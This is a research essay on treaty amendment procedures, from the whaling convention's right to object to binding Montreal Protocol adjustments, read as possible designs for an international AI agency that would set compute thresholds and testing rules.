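# Objection, opt-out and adjustment procedures as models for an AI agency's technical rules

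## How a state can be bound by a rule it voted against

International organisations and treaty bodies often revise their technical rules, such as catch limits, lists of restricted chemicals and construction standards for ships. Many of them decide by vote. Some treaties bind a state that voted against the new rule (an outvoted state), while others give it an opt-out, meaning any procedure that lets a state remain a member without being bound by that rule. The whaling convention of 1946 lets a member escape a new rule by objecting to it, whereas the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer (1987) allows a two-thirds vote to speed up the phase-out of a chemical for every party.

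An international AI agency would face the same choice. Its technical rules might set a compute threshold (the number of floating-point operations, or FLOP, above which training a model triggers a duty or a ban), the tests a developer must run before releasing a model, and the security required around the finished model. These rules would need frequent revision, and the few states whose companies can train the most capable models, chiefly the United States and China, might lose the vote on any given revision.

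### Consent as the default

Treaty law is based on consent. Under article 34 of the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which codifies how states make, change and leave treaties, a treaty creates no duties for a state that has not accepted it. Article 40 applies the same principle to amendments to the treaty itself. An amendment does not bind an existing party that declines to join it. The old text continues to govern that party's dealings with all the other parties, including those that accepted the amendment.

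Two-thirds of the states at a treaty conference can normally adopt a text, but adoption only fixes the wording. The treaty binds a state only after its government formally accepts it, usually by ratification, which often requires parliamentary approval.

All of this is only a default, however. Article 40 begins "Unless the treaty otherwise provides", and every procedure that lets a vote bind a state that voted against it relies on that exception.

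A state can also limit its obligations when it joins a treaty by making a reservation, a statement that excludes or changes one of the treaty's provisions for that state. Reservations are of limited use here, because a government can't easily reserve against a rule that other members adopt ten years later.

### Why the detail goes into an annex

The main problem with ratification is that it is slow. In *Treaty-making and treaty evolution*, the political scientist Thomas Gehring (2007) gives the example of the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases, which took about seven years to enter into force. A 1995 amendment to the Basel Convention to ban exports of hazardous waste from rich countries to poorer ones had still not entered into force in August 2006.

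Ratification also leaves members of the same treaty bound by different amendments. By November 2004, the Montreal Protocol had 188 members, but its 1990 amendment was in force for 175 of them, its 1992 amendment for 164, its 1997 amendment for 121 and its 1999 amendment for 84. These overlapping memberships make it hard to work out which obligations members have to each other.

Drafters split the treaty into a main text and an annex (sometimes called a schedule). The main text sets out the aims, institutions and voting rules, and changes to it need ratification. The annex contains the numbers and lists, and a body of the parties can change it by a quicker route. That body is often a conference of the parties, a regular meeting of all the member states. Its powers usually come from the treaty, as the Institut de Droit International's *Statute and Functions of the Conference of the Parties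 to a Treaty* (2023) explains, though some treaties leave those powers open-ended.

The case for this arrangement is strongest where knowledge changes quickly. Laurence Helfer (2007), in *Nonconsensual International Lawmaking*, points out that governments often negotiate environmental treaties before anyone understands the harm or the remedy well, and then need to revise them quickly when the science changes. Waiting for each member to consent to each revision makes that difficult.

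Changes to annexes can be major political decisions. Gehring notes that the parties to the London Convention, which governs dumping at sea, amended its annexes to ban the burning of waste at sea and to phase out the dumping of industrial and radioactive waste. Setting a compute threshold in an annex would be a similar decision, since that single number could determine which companies may train which models.

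### One vote under five procedures

Suppose a treaty has 100 parties and an annex that caps emissions of a pollutant, and the parties vote 80 to 20 to lower the cap. Which states end up bound depends on the treaty's procedure and on what governments do next. This example assumes that if the treaty requires ratification, 60 of the 80 supporters ratify within five years. It also assumes that if the treaty allows objections, 12 of the 20 opponents object, and that only 5 of those 12 could still do so if the treaty set conditions on objecting.

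| Procedure | What an outvoted state must do to stay free of the lower cap | States bound |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unanimity | Nothing more: its vote has already blocked the change | 0 |
| Ratification by each state | Nothing: it simply doesn't ratify | 60 |
| Tacit acceptance with an opt-out | Send notice before the deadline | 88 |
| Objection limited by conditions | Send notice and meet the conditions | 95 |
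| Binding majority vote | Leave the treaty | 100 |

Under unanimity, a single no vote keeps the old cap in place for everybody. Many negotiations use a softer version, consensus, which Gehring describes as the absence of any objection. This lets a lukewarm government stay silent instead of having to vote yes.

Under ratification, the states that support an amendment have to act before it binds them. In the example, 20 of them never finish ratifying, perhaps because a government fell or a parliament had other business, so they stay under the old cap with the 20 that voted no. If the treaty requires three-quarters of the parties to ratify before an amendment takes effect, 60 ratifications are too few and the lower cap binds nobody.

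Tacit acceptance shifts the burden of acting to states that don't want to be bound, because silence by a deadline (often 90 days) counts as consent. To opt out, a state must file a formal notice, called an objection, before the deadline. In the example, eight of the states that voted against the lower cap don't object, either because they don't think it's worth the effort or because they don't want to be seen objecting, so the cap binds them anyway.

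An objection usually frees only the state that makes it. Under the 1992 Baltic Sea convention, however, Gehring reports that one objection stops the change for all parties. A 1979 convention on European wildlife requires objections from a third of the parties to stop a change, and a 1992 convention on industrial accidents requires them from 16 states. Twelve objectors would therefore block the lower cap under the Baltic rule but not under the other two.

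A treaty can also keep the right to object but require the objecting state to justify its objection, as some fisheries bodies do. Here 7 of the 12 objectors fail to do so, and the cap binds them. Someone must judge the justifications, which the simpler opt-out does not require.

Under a binding majority vote, an outvoted state is bound and cannot opt out by sending a notice. Such votes are rare, as states will give up their veto or the ratification requirement but seldom both. Helfer cites a study by Bernhard Boockmann and Paul Thurner of the revision clauses in 400 environmental treaties and related texts, which found that treaties allowing adoption by majority typically also require ratification. Where changes take effect without ratification, the parties usually adopt them by consensus.

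The standard exception is the adjustment under the Montreal Protocol, which changes the control schedule of an already regulated substance and binds all parties without ratification. Even so, the parties must first try for consensus. If that fails, the two-thirds vote must include a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the developed ones. If the invented treaty had the same rule and 16 of its 30 developed members voted no, the lower cap would fail despite its 80 votes.

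Other bodies that can bind dissenters also have protections. Some amendments to the rules of the International Monetary Fund bind every member once three-fifths of the members, holding 85 percent of the voting power, accept them. The United Nations Security Council can impose duties on all UN members, but China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States can each veto a resolution. Founders seem to accept binding votes most readily when the states they most need as members are also the hardest to outvote.

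### Exit and notice

Exit means withdrawal from the treaty or organisation as a whole. Helfer (2005) observes in *Exiting Treaties* that clauses permitting it are pervasive. They typically require notice, and the leaving state remains bound until the notice period ends. Under the Vienna Convention, a state may withdraw as the treaty allows or with the consent of all the parties. If a treaty has no exit clause, states are presumed unable to leave unless the parties meant to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw. A state leaving under either exception must give at least twelve months' notice.

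These delays can matter a lot. President Trump announced the first American withdrawal from the Paris Agreement on climate change in June 2017. The agreement barred withdrawal in its first three years and then required a year's notice, so the United States did not leave until November 2020, the day after a presidential election. It rejoined under the next president, after 107 days outside the agreement.

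Under article 44 of the Vienna Convention, a state can withdraw only from the whole treaty unless the treaty provides otherwise or the parties agree. The fallback for an outvoted state without an opt-out is therefore to leave the treaty entirely, so it has to weigh the one rule it dislikes against everything else membership brings.

A state that leaves a treaty also loses some cooperation outside it. Using a dataset of all treaties registered with the United Nations, Averell Schmidt finds that after a withdrawal the other members ratify 7.9 percent fewer agreements with the departing state over the following seven years. That loss is noticeable, but it would probably not keep a great power in a treaty it thought dangerous to its security.

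A state can also stay and not comply. Helfer thinks this is the most likely response from a government determined to avoid a rule imposed on it, since renegotiation rarely succeeds for a lone objector and exit is public and has serious drawbacks. Noncompliance may never be discovered, so anyone judging a binding vote by whether members left could miss most of the damage.

### The case for binding the outvoted, and the case against

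Opt-outs may weaken a rule, because the states with most reason to object to a lower emission cap are those that would have to cut the most. If the 12 objectors in the example produced 60 percent of the pollution, a rule binding the other 88 states would cover only 40 percent of it. Opt-outs can also spread. Under the whaling convention, once one member opts out, the others get extra time to do the same. Gehring explains that this is meant to prevent a state from being bound while a competitor stays free.

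*Against Consent* (Guzman 2012) argues more broadly that international law gives consent too much weight. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that each of the emission cap's 80 supporters gains 5 units of benefit and each of its 20 opponents loses 10. The total gain is 400 and the total loss 200, so the states together are 200 better off. Economists call a change whose gains exceed its losses a Kaldor–Hicks improvement. A consent requirement is stricter because it allows only Pareto improvements, in which nobody loses.

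The winners could in principle buy the losers' consent. Paying each of the 20 opponents 11 units would cost 220 and leave the supporters with 180 to share. But Guzman argues that such bargains get harder as the number of states grows. Twenty-three states negotiated the original world trade agreement after the Second World War. By 2012 its successor organisation had 153 members, and their latest round of talks had run for over a decade without agreement.

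Guzman also argues that imperfect compliance can be worth having, in reply to the complaint that states will ignore rules they never accepted. Armies commit war crimes in most wars, but the prohibition is worth keeping if they commit fewer because of it.

The opposite worry is that binding votes deter states from joining. In Helfer's terms, requiring consent leaves international law with a participation deficit, because states that matter to a problem stay outside the rules, but binding them without consent risks a worse compliance deficit. A government that expects to be outvoted has a further reason not to join. To bring it in, negotiators must offer more benefits, softer standards, weaker monitoring, or limits on what the majority may decide. These concessions can leave a treaty with a strong voting rule but weak obligations.

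Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), a rough research note, describes the same tradeoff. Unanimity makes states more willing to join but makes decisions harder to reach, while majority voting speeds up decisions but deters states that expect to be in the minority. According to the note, about 45 percent of international organisations in the period after the Second World War used majority voting, 35 percent used unanimity and 20 percent used weighted votes. These figures don't show how common binding votes are, because a majority can also adopt a recommendation, or a text that each state must still ratify. Guzman's *Against Consent* finds that states have seldom given international bodies real lawmaking power, and then only modestly. As a softer remedy, it proposes that states give more weight to the non-binding norms that international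 organisations and tribunals issue.

Some lawyers would say the problem is overstated, since a state that joins a treaty with majority voting has agreed to the procedure in advance. Karen Scott argues in *The Dynamic Evolution of International Environmental Law* that the newer treaty procedures do not depart significantly from the principle of consent. But Christian Tomuschat, whom Helfer quotes, calls advance consent to majority amendments "a pure legal fiction". For the design of an agency, whether this counts as consent probably matters less than how a government responds to an unwelcome rule, and having accepted the procedure years earlier doesn't make the rule easier to follow.

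The effect of a binding rule depends partly on the kind of problem. Helfer separates problems where each state wants to do its part if the others do theirs from problems where each would rather leave the work to the others. Blocking money for terrorists is closer to the first kind, so a binding rule mainly assures each state that the others will do their part. Cutting pollution is closer to the second, so a binding vote also needs support such as benefits reserved for members or pressure from powerful states.

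There is too little evidence on binding votes to justify either side's confidence. Jutta Brunnée, a scholar of environmental treaties whom Helfer cites, found that besides the Montreal Protocol, only a handful of environmental treaties let the parties change similarly important annexes without an opt-out, and those require consensus. The Montreal parties had also adopted every adjustment by consensus when Helfer wrote. He concluded that nobody had yet tested such procedures on states that were fundamentally divided.

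Governments have alternatives to both consent and majority rule. If a treaty body can't decide anything, powerful states may set the rules on their own. In *The Decay of Consent* (2014), Nico Krisch looked for a turn to lawmaking without consent in competition law, climate change and terrorism financing. Krisch found that international law had kept much of its consensual character but was losing ground to informal arrangements and unilateral action, which rely less on consent and are often strongly hierarchical.

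## The whaling moratorium and the right to object

Helfer found that nobody had tested binding votes on fundamentally divided states, but opt-outs have been tested on them. The members of the International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling have disagreed for more than forty years about whether anyone should hunt whales for profit, and throughout that time an outvoted member could exempt itself from a new rule by objecting. Norway objected and is still a member. Japan withdrew its objection under American pressure and eventually left. Iceland never objected, left, and later rejoined on terms that other members disputed.

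### How articles III and V work

The convention's annex, called the Schedule, lists protected species, hunting seasons, sanctuaries, size limits, permitted equipment and the number of whales that hunters may take. The International Whaling Commission can change any of these rules by vote, with each member state casting one vote.

Under Article III, most decisions need a simple majority of the members voting, but a change to the Schedule needs three-quarters. Abstentions don't count, so a change passes only if it gets at least three yes votes for every no.

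Article V limits what the majority can adopt. A change has to serve the convention's aims, rest on scientific findings, and take account of the whaling industry and the people who buy its products. It can't restrict the number or nationality of factory ships, or give a quota to a particular ship or shore station. But the convention names no body to decide whether a change meets these conditions, so a state that thinks a change fails to meet them can argue against it, object to it or leave the convention.

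The same article sets out how to object. The days below are invented, but the periods are the real ones.

1. The Commission notifies every member of the change. If nobody objects within 90 days, it binds all of them.
2. Suppose state A objects on day 80. The change is now on hold for everyone until day 180, and every other member can use that time to object as well.
3. State B objects on day 170. Members get at least 30 days to react to an objection that arrives during this second period, so the deadline moves to day 200.
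4. State C objects on day 195. C is free of the change, but the deadline doesn't move again, because C's objection came after day 180.
5. After day 200 the change takes effect for every member except A, B and C.

A state can object without giving reasons or getting anyone's approval, and the objection lasts until the state withdraws it. Article V doesn't provide for late objections or for reviving a withdrawn one, which later mattered a great deal to Iceland and Japan.

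States were using the procedure by the 1950s. Iceland objected to one paragraph of the Schedule before the first deadline of 7 November 1954, and Denmark objected after it. The paragraph took effect for everyone else on 24 February 1955. The second 90-day period would have ended on 5 February, so Denmark's objection probably arrived late enough to trigger the 30-day extension.

### Why the drafters included it

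The major whaling nations signed the convention in December 1946, after working largely from an American draft based on existing fishing treaties. Freeland and Drysdale (2005), in *Co-Operation or Chaos?*, explain that the right to object was meant to limit the treaty's encroachment on its members' sovereignty. They quote Ray Gambell, a former secretary of the Commission, who doubted that governments would have approved the convention without that right.

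Gambell was looking back decades later, but the claim is plausible. Much of the hunting took place on the high seas, where any state could hunt as it liked. A whaling state that feared being outvoted could have stayed out of the treaty and kept whaling.

In its early years, critics called the Commission a whalers' club, and the quotas it set were far too high. Three species of great whale were commercially extinct, meaning too scarce to be worth hunting, before the Commission existed, and eight were by 2005. Freeland and Drysdale put much of the blame on weaknesses in the convention, including the right to object. But the members themselves voted for the excessive quotas, so objections can explain only part of the decline.

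Any state can join the convention, whether or not it has ever hunted whales. From the 1970s the membership changed, and the Commission turned against whaling. The right to object, which the founders had written for disputes among whaling states, came to protect those states against a majority that wanted them to stop.

### The 1982 vote

In 1982 the Commission set the catch limit for all commercial whaling at zero, starting with the 1985/86 season on the open sea and the 1986 season along the coasts. The vote was 25 to 7, with 5 abstentions (Caron 1995, *The International Whaling Commission and the North Atlantic Marine Mammal Commission*). The ban needed three-quarters of the votes cast, or 24 of 32, and would have failed if two supporters or two abstainers had voted no.

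The opponents were Brazil, Iceland, Japan, Norway, Peru, South Korea and the Soviet Union. Chile, China, the Philippines, South Africa and Switzerland abstained. The supporters included the United States, Britain, France and Australia, along with small states such as Belize and the Seychelles.

The ban has no end date, though most people call it a moratorium, which suggests something temporary. Under its text, the Commission was to assess the ban's effects on whale stocks and consider other catch limits by 1990 at the latest. As Caron points out, lifting the ban takes the same three-quarters vote as adopting it, so a little over a quarter of the members voting can keep it in place indefinitely.

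Japan, Norway, Peru and the Soviet Union objected. The other three states that had opposed the ban did not, so it bound them. The objectors included every state still hunting whales commercially on a significant scale. The IWC's *Total catches* shows that Japan, Norway and the Soviet Union killed 6,176 whales under objection in the first open-sea and coastal seasons under the ban. It shows no other commercial catch in those seasons.

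### The United States puts a price on objecting

The convention imposes no penalty for an objection, but for a time American law exposed objecting countries to economic sanctions. The Pelly Amendment, passed in 1971, allows the president to ban fish imports from a country if the Secretary of Commerce certifies that its nationals are "diminishing the effectiveness" of an international fishery conservation programme. Presidents repeatedly declined to impose a ban. In 1979 Congress added the Packwood-Magnuson Amendment, under which a certified country automatically loses at least half of its fishing allocation in American waters.

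Neither law requires a breach of the convention, so a state that had objected to a quota, and was therefore hunting lawfully, could still be certified for undermining the Commission's work. In 1974 the United States certified Japan and the Soviet Union for exceeding a quota on minke whales, a small and fairly abundant species, although both had objected to it. President Ford imposed no import ban, but after negotiations both countries agreed to keep to the next season's limits. A threat in 1978 led Chile, Peru and South Korea to join the Commission, and another in 1979 led Spain to observe a fin whale quota to which it had objected.

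Peru withdrew its objection to the moratorium in 1983. The United States cut the Soviet fishing allocation in 1985. The Soviet fleet took 3,028 Antarctic minke whales in each of the first two seasons under the moratorium and then stopped, although Russia has never withdrawn the Soviet objection.

American environmental groups wanted the sanctions to be compulsory and argued in court that the Secretary of Commerce had to certify any state whose whalers exceeded the quotas. They won in the court of appeals, but in 1986 the Supreme Court overturned that ruling by five votes to four in *Japan Whaling Association v American Cetacean Society*, holding that neither law required certification of every violation. Freeland and Drysdale complain that this allowed governments to settle whaling disputes in private. It also let American officials promise not to certify a state in exchange for something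 they wanted, and they probably got more from Japan that way than they would have through an automatic penalty.

The pressure weakened within a few years. Japan's fishing allocation in American waters shrank to almost nothing, so the United States had little left to take away, and American officials worried about counter-sanctions. In the early 1990s two international trade panels ruled against similar American import bans in a dispute over tuna fishing that killed dolphins. When the United States certified Iceland in 2004, it considered only measures that didn't affect trade.

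An AI agency could not count on this kind of help. The objectors in the 1980s depended on the markets and fishing grounds of the United States, a stronger state that favoured the moratorium. But the United States would be one of the most likely objectors to a compute threshold, and no other government has comparable leverage over it.

### Norway objects and stays

Before the ban, Norway killed an average of about 2,000 minke whales a year, according to the Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a campaign group. Under its objection, Norway took 379 in 1986 and 373 in 1987. It then stopped commercial whaling for five years and caught no more than 95 a year under scientific permits.

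Norway kept its objection on file and used it again in 1993, after the Commission had refused to adopt its own scientists' method for calculating safe catches. Norwegian whalers took the first whale of the new commercial hunt on 17 June and had taken 157 by the end of the year. Ireland's Green party called for a boycott of Statoil, the Norwegian oil company, and Norwegian sports officials feared a boycott of the coming Winter Olympics. The United States certified Norway but imposed no trade sanctions.

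Norway's minke catch rose to 625 in 1998, peaked at 736 in 2014 and was 581 in 2022. Norway sets its own quota, which was 1,406 minkes for 2025. EIA expected most of those whales to survive because catching them would earn so little. Weak demand seems to restrain Norwegian whalers more than anything the Commission does.

Norway is a voting member of the Commission. EIA's *IWC affirms ongoing support for the global moratorium on commercial whaling* reports that the members passed a resolution on commercial whaling in Lima in 2024 by 37 votes to 12, and that Norway was the only whaling country to vote against it. Iceland abstained, and Japan no longer had a vote.

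### Japan gives up its objection and eventually leaves

Japan killed 5,519 whales under its objection in the first two seasons of the ban. It then withdrew the objection in stages during 1987 and 1988. Statista's *Whaling no end in sight* attributes the withdrawal to an American threat to end Japanese fishing in United States waters. In *The Dawn of the New Whaling*, Hideki Moronuki says only that Japan acted after "some political deals". He is a senior fisheries negotiator for the Japanese government, so his account comes from a party to the dispute.

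It was a poor bargain for Japan. The fishing rights it was protecting dwindled anyway, and it could not take the objection back.

Japan could still use article VIII of the convention, which lets a member license its nationals to kill whales for scientific research, on whatever conditions the member thinks fit, and exempts those whales from the rest of the treaty. The article also requires permit holders to process the carcasses as far as practicable, and the meat was sold. Japan began with 273 Antarctic minkes in the 1987/88 season, and by 2005 it was taking 1,243 whales a year under its permits. The Commission regularly passed resolutions against the hunt, but Japan continued it.

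Article VIII worked much like an opt-out, and it was more generous than the right to object in that a state could start using it at any time. But a state relying on article VIII has to be doing research, and a court can examine whether it is, whereas an objection needs no justification.

Australia took Japan to the International Court of Justice in 2010 over its Antarctic hunt. The court ruled against Japan in 2014. According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *67th Meeting of the International Whaling Commission (IWC67)* (2018), it found that the programme's scientific aims did not justify the large number of whales killed, and it ordered a halt. Japan caught no whales in the Antarctic that winter. A year later it began a new programme there and took 333 to 335 minkes a season. It also removed whaling from the court's jurisdiction, as Legal Planet's *Japan Quitting the International Whaling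 Commission* notes, so nobody could bring the same case again.

Japan had been threatening to leave the Commission since the early 1990s. In 1993 its commissioner said it stayed because it still had a "slight hope" that the Commission would return to its original purpose. At the 2018 meeting in Florianópolis, Brazil, Japan made a last attempt to change the rules. Its package would have created a Sustainable Whaling Committee to propose catch limits for healthy stocks, and would have lowered the three-quarters requirement to a simple majority. Moronuki describes the voting change more narrowly, as applying only to proposals that a committee had already agreed by consensus. India suggested two-thirds as a compromise. The package needed three-quarters of the votes and got 27 in favour, with 41 against and 2 abstentions.

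Japan gave notice on 26 December 2018 that it would leave the International Whaling Commission. It ceased to be a member on 30 June 2019, and its whaling ships left port the next morning.

Japan's catch then fell from 640 whales in 2018, its last full year as a member, to 307 in 2020 and 270 in 2022. It stopped hunting in the Antarctic and now hunts only in its own waters. The Fisheries Agency of Japan says it sets catch limits with the method that the Commission's scientists developed, and Japanese researchers still take part in the Scientific Committee. The range of species has grown, though, and ORCA's *Japan's 2025 whaling season* counts 60 fin whales in a total of 293.

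Japan faced few consequences for leaving the International Whaling Commission. Moronuki describes foreign reactions as calm and notes that the United States, which had once forced Japan to stop commercial whaling, made no official statement against the withdrawal.

### Iceland leaves and returns with a reservation

Iceland voted against the ban but did not object before the deadline. It hunted under scientific permits until 1989, taking 116 whales in 1986 and 68 in the final year. The Commission recorded no Icelandic catch between then and 2003.

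Iceland left the International Whaling Commission in 1992. With Norway, Greenland and the Faroe Islands, it set up a rival body, the North Atlantic Marine Mammal Commission, where it could cooperate with other states that favoured whaling. But it didn't resume whaling, and by 1994 it was saying that it would rejoin the International Whaling Commission before doing so. One legal reason to rejoin was probably the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea, which requires states to work through "the appropriate international organizations" on whales. Lawyers still disagree about whether the North Atlantic body is one of them.

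Iceland applied to rejoin with a reservation meant to secure the exemption it had failed to claim in 1982. The members argued over whether to accept the reservation and whether they had any power to decide. They readmitted Iceland in 2002, on its third attempt. Iceland has used the reservation to justify commercial quotas since 2006. AWI (2018), a report by an animal welfare group, still calls the reservation disputed.

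Other members had good reason to resist Iceland's return with a reservation. If any state can leave and rejoin on those terms, a government willing to spend a few years outside can get around the 90-day deadline for objections. So far only Iceland has tried this, perhaps because the fight over its return showed how awkward the route is.

The table gives the catches for all three states, leaving out aboriginal hunts. Each Antarctic season counts towards the year in which it began.

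| Year | Norway | Japan | Iceland |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1986 | 379 | 2,769 | 116 |
| 1990 | 5 | 327 | 0 |
| 1998 | 625 | 490 | 0 |
| 2005 | 639 | 1,243 | 39 |
| 2014 | 736 | 196 | 161 |
| 2018 | 454 | 640 | 152 |
| 2022 | 581 | 270 | 148 |

Iceland's catch numbers are small, but nearly all the whales it caught in 2018 and 2022 were fin whales, which are far larger than minkes.

### Did the ban have a scientific basis?

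The whaling states say they were resisting an illegal rule. Article V requires changes to the Schedule to rest on scientific findings, and the ban applied to every stock, however plentiful. Moronuki traces the idea to a United Nations conference in 1972 that called for a ten-year halt. The Commission rejected it for lack of a scientific basis, then adopted a similar measure once opponents of whaling had enough votes. Canada complained in 1982 that the ban contradicted measures the Commission had just adopted to allow hunting at safe levels.

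Their case got stronger in the 1990s. The Commission's Scientific Committee developed the Revised Management Procedure, a method for calculating cautious catch limits from estimates of whale numbers. When the Commission declined to adopt it, the committee's British chairman resigned. The Commission endorsed the method in 1994 but would not apply it until members agreed on an inspection system. Moronuki accuses the other side of adding new demands whenever agreement was near, such as rules on how quickly whales must die and a requirement that whaling states pay for all international monitoring. By 2007 the talks were deadlocked.

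In 2014 Japan asked for a coastal quota of 17 minke whales. Japan says it had used a very cautious version of the method. It also says it asked opponents whether completing every remaining step would change their vote, and one replied that it opposed all whaling regardless. Legal Planet, which calls Japan "a pariah" at the Commission, accepts that there are hundreds of thousands of minkes and that the Scientific Committee had regularly recommended a limited hunt.

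Opponents of whaling can answer some of these arguments. At the 2018 meeting, New Zealand rejected the claim that the Commission had failed to set catch limits, since zero is a limit. The European Union pointed to unresolved discrepancies in the counts of Antarctic minkes. The demand for inspection was reasonable given how badly the Commission had managed whaling when whalers ran it. The ban also required the Commission only to consider new limits by 1990, so Moronuki overstates the text when he says it directed the Commission to set them.

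The whaling states' argument is fairly weak for 1982, when a pause could plausibly be called a precaution while scientists did the assessment. It is much stronger for the years after 1994, when the Commission had approved a method and many members opposed any hunt on principle. Nobody had the authority to settle the dispute, so each government acted on its own view of the science. Requiring an AI agency to base its thresholds on technical evidence would create the same problem unless the treaty said who decides whether the evidence is good enough.

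### A rule that neither side can change

The three-quarters requirement has kept the dispute deadlocked. In 2006 pro-whaling countries won their first majority in decades and passed a declaration calling the ban "no longer necessary". Scoop's *Japan seize majority at whaling commission* gives the vote as 33 to 32. The ban stayed in place because a simple majority can pass a declaration but can't change the Schedule.

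Opponents of whaling have also fallen short of the required three-quarters majority. At the 2018 meeting, a proposed whale sanctuary in the South Atlantic won 39 votes to 25, with 3 abstentions, but needed 48 votes to pass. The members did renew the quotas for aboriginal hunts at that meeting, by 58 votes to 7, so the Commission can still make decisions when most members of both camps agree.

Some governments have switched sides. Antigua and Barbuda, Kenya, Senegal, St Lucia and St Vincent all voted for the ban in 1982 but spoke in favour of Japan's package in 2018. Either side could lose supporters, so both have a reason to keep the threshold for change high.

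The Commission most recently met in Hobart, Australia, from 27 September to 2 October 2026, forty years after the ban took effect. Antigua and Barbuda proposed a resolution on the "sustainable use" of whales that would have opened a path back to commercial hunting, but its supporters dropped it on the last day, according to Mongabay's *International Whaling Commission rejects push to revive commercial whaling* (2026). The proposal for a South Atlantic whale sanctuary failed again. Governments have been fighting over it since the 1990s, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *«Bittere Bilanz» in Hobart* (2026). The members adopted a Hobart Declaration to mark the Commission's eightieth anniversary.

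Change may come more from Iceland's government than from the Commission. In September 2026 the government announced that it would introduce a law to ban commercial whaling permanently. The ban still needs parliament's approval. If it passes, only Norway and Japan will still hunt whales commercially, according to All Things Nordic's *Iceland Moves to End Commercial Whaling* (2026). Iceland would then be voluntarily giving up a hunt that it had tried to secure through three attempts at readmission to the Commission.

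### Did the objection keep Norway in?

The three histories fit this reading well. Norway, which had an objection, stayed, while Japan and Iceland left without one. Iceland returned only when it could do so with an exemption. Norway also had an alternative from 1992, when it helped to found the North Atlantic body. It could have followed Iceland out, but its objection let it whale and keep its vote.

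Three cases are very few, though, and the right to object hasn't always kept members in the Commission. Norway had left once before, when the right already existed, and later returned. Canada left in 1982, after the vote on the ban, though it could have objected and had given up commercial whaling a decade earlier. According to a magazine report that Caron cites, Canada wanted to avoid the unpopularity of siding with the whalers, and it feared that the Commission would move on to the small whales that Canadians still hunted. An objection applies to a single rule, so it doesn't help a government that dislikes the organisation's overall direction.

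Japan remained a member for some thirty years after giving up its objection, because article VIII allowed it to keep hunting. It left after the court had narrowed that route and the 2018 vote had ended its hope of reform. At the time it was still killing hundreds of whales a year. It gave up about half that catch in exchange for the right to hunt openly and commercially, so the size of the catch can't have been its only reason for leaving.

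Once Norway had decided to resume commercial whaling, it probably needed the objection to stay in the treaty, since otherwise it would have had to break the treaty openly or leave. Its staying may also have depended on the hunt being coastal and involving a fairly abundant species, and on the United States choosing not to punish Norway.

### Did it make the ban hollow?

In the moratorium's first two seasons, the states that did the hunting had all objected, and they killed more than 6,000 whales a year. But from 1988 until Norway resumed in 1993, no state hunted under an objection. Although the convention hadn't changed, American pressure had deterred states from using their exemptions.

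Norway killed 15,375 minke whales under its objection between 1993 and 2022. That is about 510 a year, roughly a quarter of its average before the ban. Japan killed more under scientific permits, 17,637 whales between 1987 and 2019 according to Statista. Drafters of an opt-out should therefore check the rest of the treaty for other exemptions, because a state that loses one will look for another.

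The opt-out hasn't spread either. The deadline for objecting to the ban passed in the 1980s, and only Iceland has got around it. Legal Planet notes that no new nation has started whaling and that most stocks have been recovering.

Commercial whaling has also shrunk. Hunters worldwide killed nearly 70,000 whales a year in the 1960s. In 2022 Norway, Japan and Iceland killed 999 in total. The ban does not explain all of the decline, because stocks had collapsed before 1982 and people in the whaling countries have largely stopped eating whale meat. Still, it is hard to call the ban ineffective when it coincided with such a large decline.

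The right to object is better judged against what would have happened had the convention bound everyone. Norway might have obeyed, in which case the right to object led to the killing of about 500 more minke whales a year. Or Norway might have left and hunted anyway, as Japan does now, in which case the right to object led to no extra whaling and kept Norway in the convention. The 2022 catches are evidence for the second possibility. Norway took 581 whales under an objection, Iceland took 148 under a reservation, and Japan took 270 from outside the treaty.

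The whaling moratorium remains useful even when a country objects, however. If one country kills 500 minkes, the other members' restraint still protects nearly all the whales it otherwise would. The same would be true of some AI rules, such as a duty to report safety tests, because the reports from complying states would still help. It might not be true of a limit on training the most powerful models, because a single objecting state could train a system the limit was meant to prevent.

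## Montreal Protocol adjustments that bind every party

Under the Montreal Protocol, an adjustment to a chemical's phase-out schedule binds every party, so no state can opt out as Norway did. The parties have adopted seven rounds of adjustments since 1990, mostly to make the rules much stricter. No party has withdrawn, and the treaty now has 198 parties, including the European Union.

The ozone layer in the upper atmosphere absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet radiation. In the early 1970s scientists warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, could destroy it. The Montreal Protocol, which took effect in January 1989, limits how much of each group of controlled chemicals a party may produce and consume in a year. Consumption means production plus imports minus exports, and the limit is usually a percentage of the party's own level in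 a base year such as 1986. An adjustment changes those percentages or when they apply.

### From proposal to binding rule

Article 2(9) of the *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* sets out the procedure for adjusting the controls. At least every four years, the parties must review the controls with the help of expert panels on science, environmental effects, technology and economics, and any adjustment must be based on these assessments. Neither article 2(9) nor the whaling convention appoints anyone to judge whether a change meets its evidence requirement, but the Montreal parties appoint the experts themselves and have mostly trusted them.

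The Ozone Secretariat, the treaty's small permanent staff, must send the text of a proposed adjustment to every party at least six months before the meeting that will consider it. At the meeting, the parties can vote only if "every effort" to reach consensus has failed.

After the parties adopt an adjustment, the United Nations Secretary-General, who keeps the treaty's official records, notifies every party. The adjustment takes effect six months after that notice unless the parties choose another date. No government has to ratify it, there is no period for objections, and article 18 bars reservations.

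The parties adopted the first adjustments in London on 29 June 1990, and the adjustments entered into force on 7 March 1991, according to the Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990). With the six months' notice before the meeting, a government had at least fourteen months between seeing a proposal and having to comply with it.

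The parties can also adjust the weights they use to add different chemicals together. Each chemical's weight is its ozone-depleting potential, which measures how much damage a tonne of it does compared with a tonne of a standard CFC. In 1995 the parties lowered the figure for methyl bromide, a farm fumigant, from 0.7 to 0.6. Changes like this matter where one limit covers several chemicals, because they alter how much of the allowance each one uses.

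### Who can block a vote

A two-thirds vote has never been enough on its own to adopt an adjustment. Under the original text, reproduced in HMSO's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990), the parties voting yes also had to account for at least half of the total consumption of the controlled chemicals. The Ozone Secretariat's *The London Amendment (1990)* (1990) shows that the parties replaced this test with the present one, a majority in both the developing and the developed group.

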